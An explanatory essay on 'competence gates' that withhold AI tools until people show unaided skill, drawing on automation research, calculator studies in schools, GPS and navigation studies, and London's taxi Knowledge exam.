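# Should AI help be withheld until a person can do the work unaided?

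## What does it mean to make AI help depend on unassisted skill?

A competence gate is a rule that lets people use a tool only after they pass a test of doing the work without it. Suppose a software company hires a junior programmer and keeps the AI code assistant switched off for the first few months. The company then gives the programmer a small program with a fault planted in it. If the programmer can find, explain and repair the fault unaided, the company switches the assistant on. Otherwise, the programmer practices more and tries again. The test measures unassisted skill, which is how well a person does a task without the tool. The company has this rule because the assistant will sometimes make mistakes when it later writes most of the code, and a programmer who never learned to find faults may be unable to catch them.

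At least one employer already runs a gate. Valon, a 320-person New York firm that makes mortgage-servicing software, withholds AI tools from new recruits in finance, human resources and operations, including senior ones, until a manager judges that they understand the work well enough to spot the AI's mistakes (Smith, *Valon's AI onboarding rule*, 2026). That judgement is a looser standard than a test. Engineers are exempt because their colleagues already review code before it ships, so at Valon the junior programmer above would get the assistant at once. Cost was also a reason for the restriction, which is expected to cut the firm's AI bill from a reported $15–20 million a year to $4–5 million.

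Proposals in medicine are more formal. In *AI In Dental Education*, Quinn (2026) adapts for dentists a three-phase scheme that Ke and colleagues devised for medical students. In the first phase, students read radiographs and plan treatments with AI disabled, and defend their reasoning in written and oral examinations. Only those who reach these milestones move to the second phase, where they look for errors in AI-generated reports and compare their unaided work with their work with AI. In the third phase, they use AI with patients under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and airline safety staff, suggests only that access to clinical AI should "perhaps" wait for basic competency. Neither paper tests its proposal.

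Anyone who requires people to pass a test of unassisted skill before using AI has to decide how much AI help a pass allows. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how doctors and AI systems influence each other, a clinician with long general experience may still understand little about a particular presentation. If that is right, passing one test cannot qualify someone to use every tool, and skill has to be tested task by task.

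### Rules that resemble a gate

Under an attempt-first rule, the programmer has the assistant from the first day but must try each problem before it helps. The rule applies at every skill level, so a programmer with twenty years of experience must also try first. The Association of American Medical Colleges describes teaching guidance of this kind, under which students should use their own brain first and check the AI second.

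Gradual withdrawal starts with full help and reduces it as skill grows, whereas a gate gives no help until the person can do the work unaided and full help after that. Under gradual withdrawal, the assistant might write whole repairs in the first month, give only hints in the third and give nothing by the sixth.

A recency rule requires people who have already qualified to practise or sit a new test without the tool at fixed intervals to keep their licence or role. Ong and colleagues propose something similar, asking the profession to consider a minimum amount of unaided practice for working clinicians. Aviation has long had a related rule. US airline pilots may not serve unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days, a regulation that Gan and Gan (2026) cite in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

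Under an outright ban, no level of unassisted skill qualifies a person for AI help. A gate gives access to those who pass, but if almost nobody passes, it has nearly the same effect as a ban.

A gate can also limit the kind of help instead of its timing. *Junior developers aren't obsolete* (2025), from GitHub, the company behind the Copilot code assistant, suggests that learners turn off inline completions (code that appears as they type) for a while and keep the chat window for questions. Quinn's first phase makes a similar exception, letting students study with AI as long as it doesn't do the reasoning they are there to learn. Anyone setting a gate therefore has to specify which help it withholds, and can combine a strict gate on finished answers with generous access to explanations.

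### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry behind making AI help depend on unassisted skill is much older than code assistants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where a computer handles normal running while a human operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The central irony is that automation removes the practice the operator needs to take over.

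The argument begins with the moment when an operator has to take over from an automated system. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how hard and how soon to act, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced at controlling the process by hand. Such an operator tends to overcorrect, which makes the process swing around its target, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall well what they recall often. Operators have to take over when the plant is misbehaving, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does.

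The problem goes unnoticed for a while because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge feared that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have that experience, and classroom teaching would not replace it, because this kind of knowledge develops through use and through feedback on whether it worked.

Watching for faults is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another difficulty for the simplest case for a gate is that engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Even an operator who could run the plant by hand can't follow such a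 computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. This is closer to a recency rule than to a gate, because it is about keeping a skill and barely addresses who may use the machine. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training.

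*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, which are programs that work through many steps on their own. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", where the overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's errors.

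Gan and Gan turn the last irony into an economic model, in which an organisation pays to maintain its staff's skill at finding errors and also owns an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer errors additional human skill removes while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors on a normal day, and the one with the worst catches 86.8 percent. On the day the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 percent and 75.0 percent respectively. These figures come from chosen parameters, not from measurements of a real workplace. In the model, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because that is cheaper on average, so the loss can happen without anyone being careless.

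### Never-skilling, deskilling and automation bias

Suppose three programmers each approve the same faulty repair from a code assistant and are then asked to find the fault without its help.

One programmer can't find the fault, and never could, because an assistant did this work all through training. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work while the person was meant to be learning it. Another programmer can't find the fault today but would have found it five years ago. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. The third programmer finds the fault within a minute, but had deferred to the assistant because its answer looked fine. This is automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

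*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists all three among the risks of handing clinical reasoning to AI. It also lists mis-skilling, in which learners pick up the tool's mistakes and biases.

The three approvals look identical from the outside but call for different remedies. Never-skilling calls for protected practice during training, which is where a gate fits most naturally. A gate does little against deskilling, because someone who passes a test at twenty-five may have lost the skill by forty; the obvious remedy is regular practice. Automation bias is harder to remedy, and the third programmer would pass the gate. Gan and Gan, summarising a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that experts show this bias too and that training or instructions have not prevented it. Changing the order of work might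 help instead. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own, which is a reason to make reviewers commit to a view first.

People can also miss an error because they have lost track of what is going on, and no test of skill will detect that. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A fully skilled person called in without that time lacks this feel, and so does a good programmer who opens a large change that an AI agent made overnight.

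### How much should a learner have to do alone?

The hope that withholding help will build skill rests partly on the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they merely read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named the effect in 1978. In their experiments, people either read a pair of related words or read the first word and supplied the second from its opening letter. They remembered the words they had supplied better. By analogy, a programmer who reads an AI assistant's finished repair will retain less of it than one who worked the repair out. Bainbridge similarly suspected that if a control-room display presents the state of the plant so well that the operator needn't think, the operator may learn little about the plant.

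Debugging is very different from learning word pairs, and the effect supports effort in general rather than any particular rule. An attempt-first rule also makes people produce something before they see an answer.

The other idea, the assistance dilemma, is the question of when a tutor should give information and when to let the learner work it out. Too little help leaves the learner stuck, and too much does the work the learner would have learned from. RokSpark, a firm with a commercial interest because it is building an AI coach, gives an example in which a learner can't see why being near nature might change how people behave in a conflict. The coach could explain the whole chain from rest to attention to self-control. Or it could ask what happens to people's patience when they are mentally tired, add one fact if that fails, and stop as soon as the learner can take the next step. The firm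 accepts that some situations need a direct explanation.

A competence gate is a crude answer to this dilemma because it withholds all help until a certain day and then allows all of it, whereas a good tutor adjusts from minute to minute. The gate also seems to conflict with the expertise-reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can become redundant, or even get in the way, once they know the subject. That effect suggests helping beginners most, but a gate helps them least. A defender of the gate can reply that guidance is different from answers, since a beginner can reason with a worked explanation but has nothing left to work out when given a finished repair. The reply is fair, but it only justifies withholding finished answers.

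### Four premises

The case for a competence gate depends on four premises. Any of them could be false even if the others were true, so each must be tested separately against the evidence from calculators, satellite navigation, medicine and programming.

1. Unassisted skill helps people catch a tool's errors. Doing a task and checking it are different activities, and a gate that tests the doing relies on the ability to carry over. Gan and Gan call the ability that matters here verification capacity: the ability of people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. A gate could test that directly. Valon's managers are supposed to judge something like it, and Quinn's students have to correct faulty AI reports, though only after they have shown that they can do the work themselves.

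2. Early help stops skill forming, or constant help erodes it. These are separate claims, about learners and about experienced people, and a gate at the start of a career addresses only the claim about learners. Evidence for either has to come from performance with the tool switched off, because good work done with an assistant may reflect the person, the assistant or both. The trial in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched programmers learn an unfamiliar code library with and without AI bears on this premise.

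3. Withholding help prevents this better than milder measures. A study that compares people who had AI with people who had none cannot establish this, however large the difference it finds. The comparison has to be with an attempt-first rule, with hints in place of answers, or with help that tapers off.

4. The skill lasts long enough, and stays relevant enough, to repay the cost. The junior programmer works more slowly for months so as to be a better check on the assistant for years. That bargain fails if the skill fades soon after the test. It also fails if the skill survives but the assistant improves, so that the mistakes it still makes are no longer ones that a person who can debug by hand would see.

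## What did calculators do to children who could not yet calculate?

Schools had this argument about pocket calculators decades ago. A calculator does the work that a child in an arithmetic lesson is meant to learn, so if early help stops a skill from forming, arithmetic is a good place to look for evidence of harm.

### Pooled results from classrooms

Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, covered the effects of calculators in 79 research reports on pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. Hembree used meta-analysis, which converts the findings of many studies to a common scale and averages them. The reports yielded 529 effects on that scale. Hembree and Donald Dessart, who supervised the dissertation, published the findings as an article in 1986.

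When teachers added calculators to ordinary maths lessons, the average pupil got better at paper-and-pencil work, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. Pupils with calculators also had a better attitude to maths and more confidence in their ability. The exception was grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

The grade 4 exception is hard to interpret. If calculators harm children who cannot yet calculate, the harm should be at least as bad in the youngest grades, but Hembree didn't find it there. Perhaps pupils do most of their practice in long multiplication and division in grade 4, so a calculator displaces more practice then. The exception could also be chance, since one grade is fairly likely to look different when several hundred effects are split by grade.

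*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated the work with 307 effects from 53 studies dated 1984 to June 2000. It also separated the results by whether pupils had calculators during the test. This distinction matters for a competence gate because a mark earned with a calculator doesn't show what a pupil knows. A girl who has never learned 7 × 8 can use the calculator, write 56 and get the mark.

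| Pupils | Calculation skills when the test allowed calculators | Calculation skills when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability, all grades | Improved | Improved |
| Average ability, kindergarten to grade 8 | Improved | No difference |
| Average ability, high school | Improved | Improved |
| High ability, all grades | Improved | No difference |

Problem solving improved in every grade, even when pupils took the test without a calculator. The harm that Hembree saw in grade 4 didn't reappear, although an average over kindergarten to grade 8 could hide harm in a single grade.

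The results for low-ability pupils are a problem for anyone who wants to withhold calculators until children can calculate unaided. These pupils gained paper-and-pencil skill from lessons with calculators, yet they would have to wait longest to use them. But the teachers in these studies added calculators to traditional instruction, so the children presumably kept practising by hand. People who favour withholding calculators mainly fear a tool that replaces practice. Ellington also had too little data to say whether pupils retained their skills, and the analysis could not address whether they transferred them to new kinds of work.

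### One class period with third graders

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* describes an experiment in which the calculator did replace practice, run by the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, then an undergraduate. Third graders, aged eight or nine, spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer themselves, while the others read it from a calculator. All of them used a calculator to check their answers, then took a test that included problems they had practised and problems they had not.

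The effect of the calculator depended on how many multiplication facts a child already knew. Among children who knew few, those who had worked out the answers did better on the test than those who had read them off a calculator. This advantage shrank as prior knowledge rose, and children who knew more did equally well either way. There were signs that the advantage extended to problems the children hadn't practised. Calculator users got through more problems and made fewer errors during the lesson, so the weaker children among them learned less even though they probably saw more correct answers than similar children who worked out the answers themselves.

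So in this classroom, the generation effect helped only the beginners. This supports the reply of the gate's defenders to the expertise-reversal effect, because a calculator gives an answer without any guidance.

The experiment is close to a direct test of a competence gate, which makes sense only if the tool holds back people below some level of unassisted skill and is harmless to people above it. An average harm across all users would not alone justify treating novices differently from experts. Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz took each child's existing knowledge into account and found the pattern that a gate requires. Rittle-Johnson concluded, roughly as a supporter of a gate would, that children should first learn to calculate on their own and that calculators are fine afterwards, even for basic multiplication facts.

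Even so, the experiment doesn't favour a gate over milder rules. The weaker children who did well worked out each problem and then checked it with a calculator, as they would under an attempt-first rule. A gate would have taken the calculator away from them entirely, which the experiment didn't test because all the children had one. The result supports keeping the answer from beginners until they have tried the problem, and either rule would do that. It also doesn't suggest a natural pass mark, because the benefit of working without the calculator faded gradually as knowledge increased.

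The experiment also lasted only one class period, so it can't show whether the weaker children would still have been behind a month later, or whether a term of calculator practice would have widened or closed the gap. A child who keeps seeing 7 × 8 = 56 on a display may eventually remember it. Many of the children had never used a calculator before and enjoyed the novelty, which wouldn't last a term. "Hurt" here means that the calculator users did worse than similar children who practised by working out the answers, though they may still have learned something.

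### Trying to remember first

Another experiment used much more repetition, though with adults. Because people have practised real arithmetic for different lengths of time, Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, used sums with letters, such as A + 4 = E, where E is the fourth letter after A. Thirty-two undergraduates practised six of these sums 36 times each in their heads, and another six 36 times each on a laptop that worked as a letter calculator. After every answer, they saw the complete correct sum for a second and a half, so they had the same chance to memorise it with or without the calculator. They took a test without the calculator after each kind of practice.

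The students got 90.5 percent of the test right after practising in their heads and 86.4 percent after practising with the calculator. Half of the test sums were new, and the type of practice made no difference to those, so the overall gap somewhat understates its effect on the practised sums. The students were about 10 percent more accurate on sums they had practised in their heads than on new ones, but they were no more accurate on sums they had practised with the calculator, despite 36 repetitions.

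Practice without the calculator taught the students particular facts but did not make them better at counting through the alphabet. Pyke and colleagues suggest that the students may already have been as good at counting as they were going to get. A child learning arithmetic has more room to improve, so the experiment may understate what a child gains from working things out.

The students also overestimated what they had learned with the calculator. After each practice answer, they reported whether they knew it from memory. By the end of practice, they reported knowing 71 percent of the answers when working in their heads and 64 percent when using the calculator. On the test, they reported recalling 70 percent of the sums they had practised in their heads but only 48 percent of those practised with the calculator. Seeing a familiar answer on a display may feel much like remembering it. This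 is a good reason for someone else to decide when a learner is ready, whether through a test or a manager's judgement, as at Valon.

The test result may not apply to training overseers, because the test required people to produce answers, whereas an overseer often has to recognise whether an answer is right. Pyke and colleagues suggested that people who practise with a calculator may still recognise a correct sum that they can't produce, and they were running an experiment on this when they wrote. If they are right, someone who learned with a calculator could be worse at doing sums but just as good at checking them.

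*Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018) reports a later experiment in which people learning unfamiliar sums could answer from memory if they knew the answer. Otherwise, depending on the condition, they had to work it out in their heads, use an ordinary calculator, or use a calculator with scrambled keys, which made it irritating to use. People later recalled the answers best after practising with the scrambled calculator.

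The researchers had expected people to try harder to remember an answer when the alternative was a nuisance. Trying to recall something makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. But people who had started calculating rarely stopped because they remembered the answer. The researchers therefore advise learners to try to recall an answer before computing it.

This result supports an attempt-first rule more than a gate. The people who had no calculator didn't do best. Searching their memories before doing anything else seems to have been what helped people, and an awkward calculator encouraged that more than having none. But memorising sums is a small part of what a programmer or a doctor learns, and an awkward tool might just be annoying when there is no memorised answer to recall.

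### England's gate for calculators

For over a decade, the *National curriculum in England* has said that schools should introduce calculators only near the end of key stage 2, which covers ages seven to eleven, and only "if written and mental arithmetic are secure". The calculators are meant to help pupils understand concepts and explore more complex number problems. Under the same curriculum, pupils should have memorised their multiplication tables up to 12 by the end of year 4, when they are eight or nine.

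The rule therefore sets both a skill condition and an age condition. An eight-year-old whose arithmetic is secure still has to wait, although a rule based on skill alone would let that child use a calculator. A struggling eleven-year-old may leave primary school without meeting the skill condition.

The idea of delaying calculators until children can calculate is older than the rule. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 October 1995 vol 264 cc372-3W* (1995), the official record of Parliament, an MP named Rooker asked the government to defer calculators until pupils were "fully adept in basic arithmetic processes". The minister replied that the revised curriculum already put more emphasis on basic skills and that calculators allowed more ambitious work once pupils had mastered the basics.

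By 2011, the government was more worried. The Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* reports that Nick Gibb, then schools minister, thought too many children relied on calculators and that their arithmetic had suffered. Gibb wanted children to know their tables by heart first, and pointed out that the best-performing school systems used calculators only in the upper primary years. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 30th November 2011* (2011), an MP said that only 2 percent of England's ten-year-olds did not use calculators, the lowest share of any country in a 2007 international study. The MP also complained that the calculator section of a national test asked how many roses, at 40p each, a person could buy for exactly £2.

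These comparisons are weak evidence that calculators cause poor arithmetic, because countries that restrict calculators also differ from England in how they train teachers, what they teach and when they teach it. Ellington's results come from comparing pupils who used calculators in class with pupils who didn't, and they give little support to the claim that ordinary classroom use weakens arithmetic.

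The curriculum doesn't define "secure" or provide a test of it, so teachers have to decide. *A blanket calculator ban for primary just does not add up* (Tes) objects that the required basic skills are unspecified, that no evidence supports the criticism of calculators, and that nobody would keep children away from computers on the same grounds. The curriculum doesn't impose the blanket ban in the article's title, but the government also removed calculators from the tests at the end of key stage 2, as the maths consultant Corinne Angier recounts in *From soundbite to sound practice*. A teacher preparing ten- and eleven-year-olds for those tests has little reason to use calculators beforehand, even with pupils who have met the condition.

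The effect of the rule would be difficult to measure. Schools had to apply it along with the rest of a new curriculum, including the demand for early mastery of tables, so a rise in arithmetic scores could have several causes. Removing calculators from the tests also changed what the scores measured, because a pupil's mark in an older test might depend partly on the calculator. Ellington dealt with this problem by separating tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not.

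### Alongside arithmetic or after it?

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds and reviews research on teaching, is more favourable to calculators in *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*. It looked at international evidence on pupils aged nine to fourteen and concluded that calculators can improve both calculation and problem solving, provided teachers also teach mental methods. It recommends that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils use them more often so they learn to decide when a calculator is worth using.

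The foundation agrees with the government that children should know their number facts, but it wants calculators used alongside mental arithmetic, while the curriculum puts them after it. The foundation's evidence mostly concerns children older than the third graders in Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's experiment, so it doesn't contradict the finding that calculators can set back a child who knows few number facts.

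Cambridge Mathematics' research summary *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics learning?* (2017) goes further in defending early use. It reports that pupils who have unrestricted access to calculators from an early age do not appear to rely on them, the opposite of what Gibb feared. It acknowledges that policy issues have left gaps in the research, and recommends redesigning the curriculum around calculators instead of just adding them to existing lessons. The success of early access may therefore depend on how teachers design the tasks.

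In an example from the Education Endowment Foundation, a pupil about to enter 4271.3 × 289.6 into a calculator should first work out that the answer is roughly 4000 × 300, or 1,200,000. If the display then reads about 123,000, the pupil knows they made a mistake entering the calculation. They can notice this without being able to do the full multiplication by hand, so requiring pupils to pass a test of long multiplication before using a calculator would check a different skill from the estimating that catches the error.

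The government's proposed curriculum puts more weight on estimation. The draft in the Department for Education's *Mathematics*, published on 30 November 2026, still introduces calculators near the end of key stage 2 if pupils' arithmetic is secure. But it drops the word "only" from that sentence and adds that calculator use should always go with estimation and approximation. Teachers would also have to teach pupils when not to use a calculator. According to the department's *Education for all* (2026), the consultation closes on 7 February 2027, and schools would start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028.

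Unlike the existing calculator rule, the draft also mentions AI. Under the draft, technological tools, including AI, "should not replace the development of secure mathematical understanding, reasoning and fluency". This is much looser than the calculator rule because it sets no age for introducing AI in maths lessons and doesn't require pupils to have secure arithmetic first.

### From calculators to AI

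The risk to beginners probably carries over to AI, since a programmer who accepts a finished bug fix has done no more of the work than a child who reads 56 from a calculator display. Programmers who learn this way may also overestimate what they could do alone, as the students with the letter calculator did.

However, a calculator does only the arithmetic. A child who uses one for the flower-shop question still has to ignore the tulips and daffodils, see that the problem needs division and convert £2 to 200 pence. An AI assistant can take the whole question and return the answer, five. Calculators may have improved problem solving in Ellington's studies because they removed the arithmetic and left the rest of the problem to the pupil. If so, those results overstate the benefit of a tool that can do the rest as well. But an AI assistant can also give a hint or explain a method without revealing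 the answer, which an ordinary calculator can't do. A beginner therefore loses more when a school withholds all AI help than when it withholds calculators.

Calculators are also almost never wrong. In the 2008 experiment by Pyke and colleagues, students using the calculator gave the right answer 99.4 percent of the time, and the researchers attributed the remaining errors to typing. A person who can't multiply therefore risks little by trusting a calculator, and the main reasons to learn arithmetic are things like speed and preparation for harder maths. Catching mistakes matters far more with AI. Studies of how children learn with accurate calculators can't show whether unaided skill helps people catch mistakes, although other researchers have rigged calculators to give wrong answers and recorded who noticed. Typing errors are often easy to spot with a rough estimate such as 4000 × 300, because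 they can make an answer ten times too small. A code assistant's faulty fix may run without an error message and look reasonable, and a programmer has no similar estimate to check it against.

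## Does satellite navigation weaken the ability to find the way?

Most of the evidence on calculators concerns children who were still learning arithmetic. Satellite navigation (GPS) is more useful for studying whether people lose a skill they already have, because many drivers could find their way before they owned a device. GPS also takes over more of the job than a calculator does. A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to choose a route, look for landmarks or keep track of where they are.

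GPS could do two kinds of damage. Someone who has always followed it to a friend's house may be unable to get there without it, but a drive or two unaided would probably fix that. Years of following directions could also make people bad at learning any new place, which would be much worse.

### Cues and mental maps

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways of finding the way unaided. People can build a mental map by learning where landmarks lie in relation to each other, which depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also supports memory for events. Or they can learn a chain of responses to cues, such as turning left at the church, which depends on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits. The chain works well on a familiar route but is rigid. If the road by the church is closed,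 a driver with a mental map can work out another way.

Someone who follows an instruction to turn right at the next junction is responding to a cue. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore expected heavy GPS users to rely more on cues and less on mental maps, even with the device switched off. They cite a brain-imaging study in which people moved through a film simulation of a city. The hippocampus was less active when people were told where to turn than when they chose for themselves. But lower activity while people are getting help doesn't show that they lose any ability afterwards.

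Another explanation is that GPS divides people's attention. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reviews the idea that people who keep switching between the screen and the road take in less of what they pass. If this is the only cause, GPS stops people from learning the place they are driving through but doesn't weaken their ability to learn the next one.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

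Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked about their GPS habits over the years and estimated their lifetime hours of use. The drivers then worked through two virtual mazes without GPS.

In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids around it. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could learn that the object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids, or just to go left whenever they saw the pyramids. Both methods worked until the researchers re-paired the paths, which changed the view. Going left then led to the wrong path, but drivers who knew the object's position could still find the correct one. The drivers took this test twice, and the second attempt also measured whether they had learned from their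 mistakes. After the other maze, which had eight paths, they drew a map of it and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back, and 13 came. The table gives the main correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative number means more GPS use went with worse performance or, among the 13, with a steeper decline.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and performance (50 drivers) | GPS hours since the first test and change in performance (13 drivers) |
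|---|---|---|
| Re-paired paths, first attempt | −0.22 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Re-paired paths, second attempt | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | −0.57 (not significant) |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are small. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS use accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in performance. Lifetime GPS hours had no significant relation to how quickly people learned either maze. Time spent driving doesn't seem to explain the correlations, since lifetime driving hours were unrelated to performance.

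The follow-up correlations are larger but very imprecise. The interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relation could be very strong or very weak. The two sets of results also differ on the re-paired paths. Greater lifetime use was associated with worse first attempts, while greater use since the first test was associated with a decline only in second attempts. In a sample of 13, either a real effect or noise could produce this inconsistency.

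Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 55 correlations between their measures of GPS habits and navigation. Sixteen were significant, all in the harmful direction, whereas chance alone would produce about three. The measures overlap, which weakens this evidence, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and many of the participants were students who had since moved away or couldn't be reached. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions. Topete and colleagues calculated that a study needs 191 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20.

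### Pooled results

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. People who used GPS more tended to know an environment's layout less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). For wayfinding, which means getting to places, the correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41 that is consistent with either harm or benefit.

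The wayfinding figure provides little evidence about unassisted skill, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review let the GPS group use GPS during the test. In one of these eight, by Münzer and colleagues, people following GPS directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but they learned the layout less well. Calculators had much the same effect on the weaker third graders in Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's experiment.

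In all five studies that compared people's GPS use, mostly self-reported, with their knowledge of a place's layout, heavier users knew less. Six other studies gave GPS to some people and a map, a compass, spoken directions or nothing to others, then tested their knowledge of the layout. The GPS users did worse in two of these, better on at least one measure in two, and about the same in two. These experiments are better evidence of whether GPS itself stops people learning a layout, because the researchers decided who used it. Their mixed results suggest that some of the correlation in the first five studies comes from the kind of person who chooses GPS. However, most of the experiments tested what people had just learned about one place, so they can't rule out a slow decline over years. Miola and colleagues also judged that 69 percent of the studies they reviewed had a moderate or high risk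 of bias.

### Do poor navigators just use GPS more?

Relying on GPS may make people worse at navigating, but people who already navigate badly may also rely on it more. Topete and colleagues point out that both could be true at once: an unconfident navigator relies on GPS, gets less practice and becomes even less confident.

Topete and colleagues questioned 249 people, mostly students. Those who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.56) and were more anxious about getting lost (0.43). Only 61 of them took an objective test, in which they learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed towards them and placed them on a map. People who felt more dependent did worse (−0.34). How much they used turn-by-turn directions was not significantly related to their score (−0.23), although following turns is what should cause the harm if GPS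 trains people to respond to cues. The sample is too small to read much into the difference between those two results. But feeling dependent on GPS is partly a judgement about one's own ability, so poor navigators would tend to feel more dependent even if GPS did no harm.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that poor navigation did not drive GPS use in their study, because the heaviest users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings didn't track ability. They were unrelated to performance in the eight-path maze, and drivers who rated themselves highly did worse on the re-paired paths. Heavy and light users could therefore have differed considerably in ability before they bought a device, even if they rated themselves similarly.

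Some researchers have found no link between GPS use and how well people find their way. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* (2022), Yan, Li and colleagues asked 108 students to study a building on a 3D street map and then find it on a rotated 2D one. Students who depended more on GPS were just as accurate and fast, although in some subgroups they needed more glances. Yavuz, a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, found no relation between GPS use and how well people find their way in new places with a map.

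*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that healthy older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. The paper suggests that these drivers may have formed their spatial abilities before GPS was common. If so, the risk is that people who grow up with GPS never learn to find their way (never-skilling), rather than that people who already can will lose the ability (deskilling). But the result would be the same if GPS were harmless to everyone.

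A good experiment would settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign a few hundred regular drivers to use GPS on every trip or on none for a year, check their phones for compliance, and test everyone's navigation without GPS in an unfamiliar place before and after. Random assignment would spread good and bad navigators evenly between the groups. Following people for years, as Dahmani and Bohbot did, shows whether heavy use comes before a decline, but something else, such as a move to a new city, might affect both GPS use and navigation ability. Recruiting both new and experienced drivers would distinguish failing to develop the skill from losing it.

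In the review by Miola and colleagues, the study that comes closest to testing whether satellite navigation weakens the ability to find the way is a 2018 study by Fajnerová and colleagues. Over three months, it compared a group that used GPS with a group that had no aids. It found no difference in how well people judged directions or how efficiently they found their way. Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with the years of use that people worry about.

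### The Knowledge of London

London has tested its taxi drivers' unaided navigation since 1865. To drive a black cab, candidates must pass "the Knowledge". *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) describes this as learning the layout of about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross, along with thousands of places of interest. In a series of oral examinations called appearances, candidates must give the shortest route between two points. At the time of the paper, training typically took three to four years, and 50 to 60 percent of trainees never qualified.

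The Knowledge is a real competence gate because nobody passes it without showing unassisted skill. But it controls access to a job, whereas the junior programmer's gate controls access to a tool. Anyone in London can use GPS, and drivers of minicabs, which must be booked in advance, need only pass a much simpler route-planning test. Transport for London's *Taxi and private hire action plan 2025* (2025) reports about 108,000 licensed drivers of minicabs and other private hire vehicles and fewer than 17,000 taxi drivers, so most people who drive Londoners for hire never pass the Knowledge.

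Woollett and Maguire followed 79 male trainees from the start of their training, along with 31 men who weren't training. Forty-one trainees qualified. Thirty-nine of them came back for a second round of tests and brain scans, as did 20 who had failed or given up. At the start, the groups didn't differ in IQ, memory or brain structure. By the end, the grey matter in the back part of the hippocampus had grown in every trainee who qualified and returned. The researchers found no significant growth in the trainees who didn't qualify or in the men who hadn't trained.

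The trainees who didn't qualify had trained for about as many months as those who did, but for only 17 hours a week rather than 35. Most of those who gave up blamed the time it took, money or family commitments. The trainees who didn't qualify had still learned a good deal. When asked which of two London landmarks was closer to a third, both groups of trainees did better than the men who hadn't trained. A pass mark therefore doesn't distinguish people who have learned a lot about London from those who have learned nothing.

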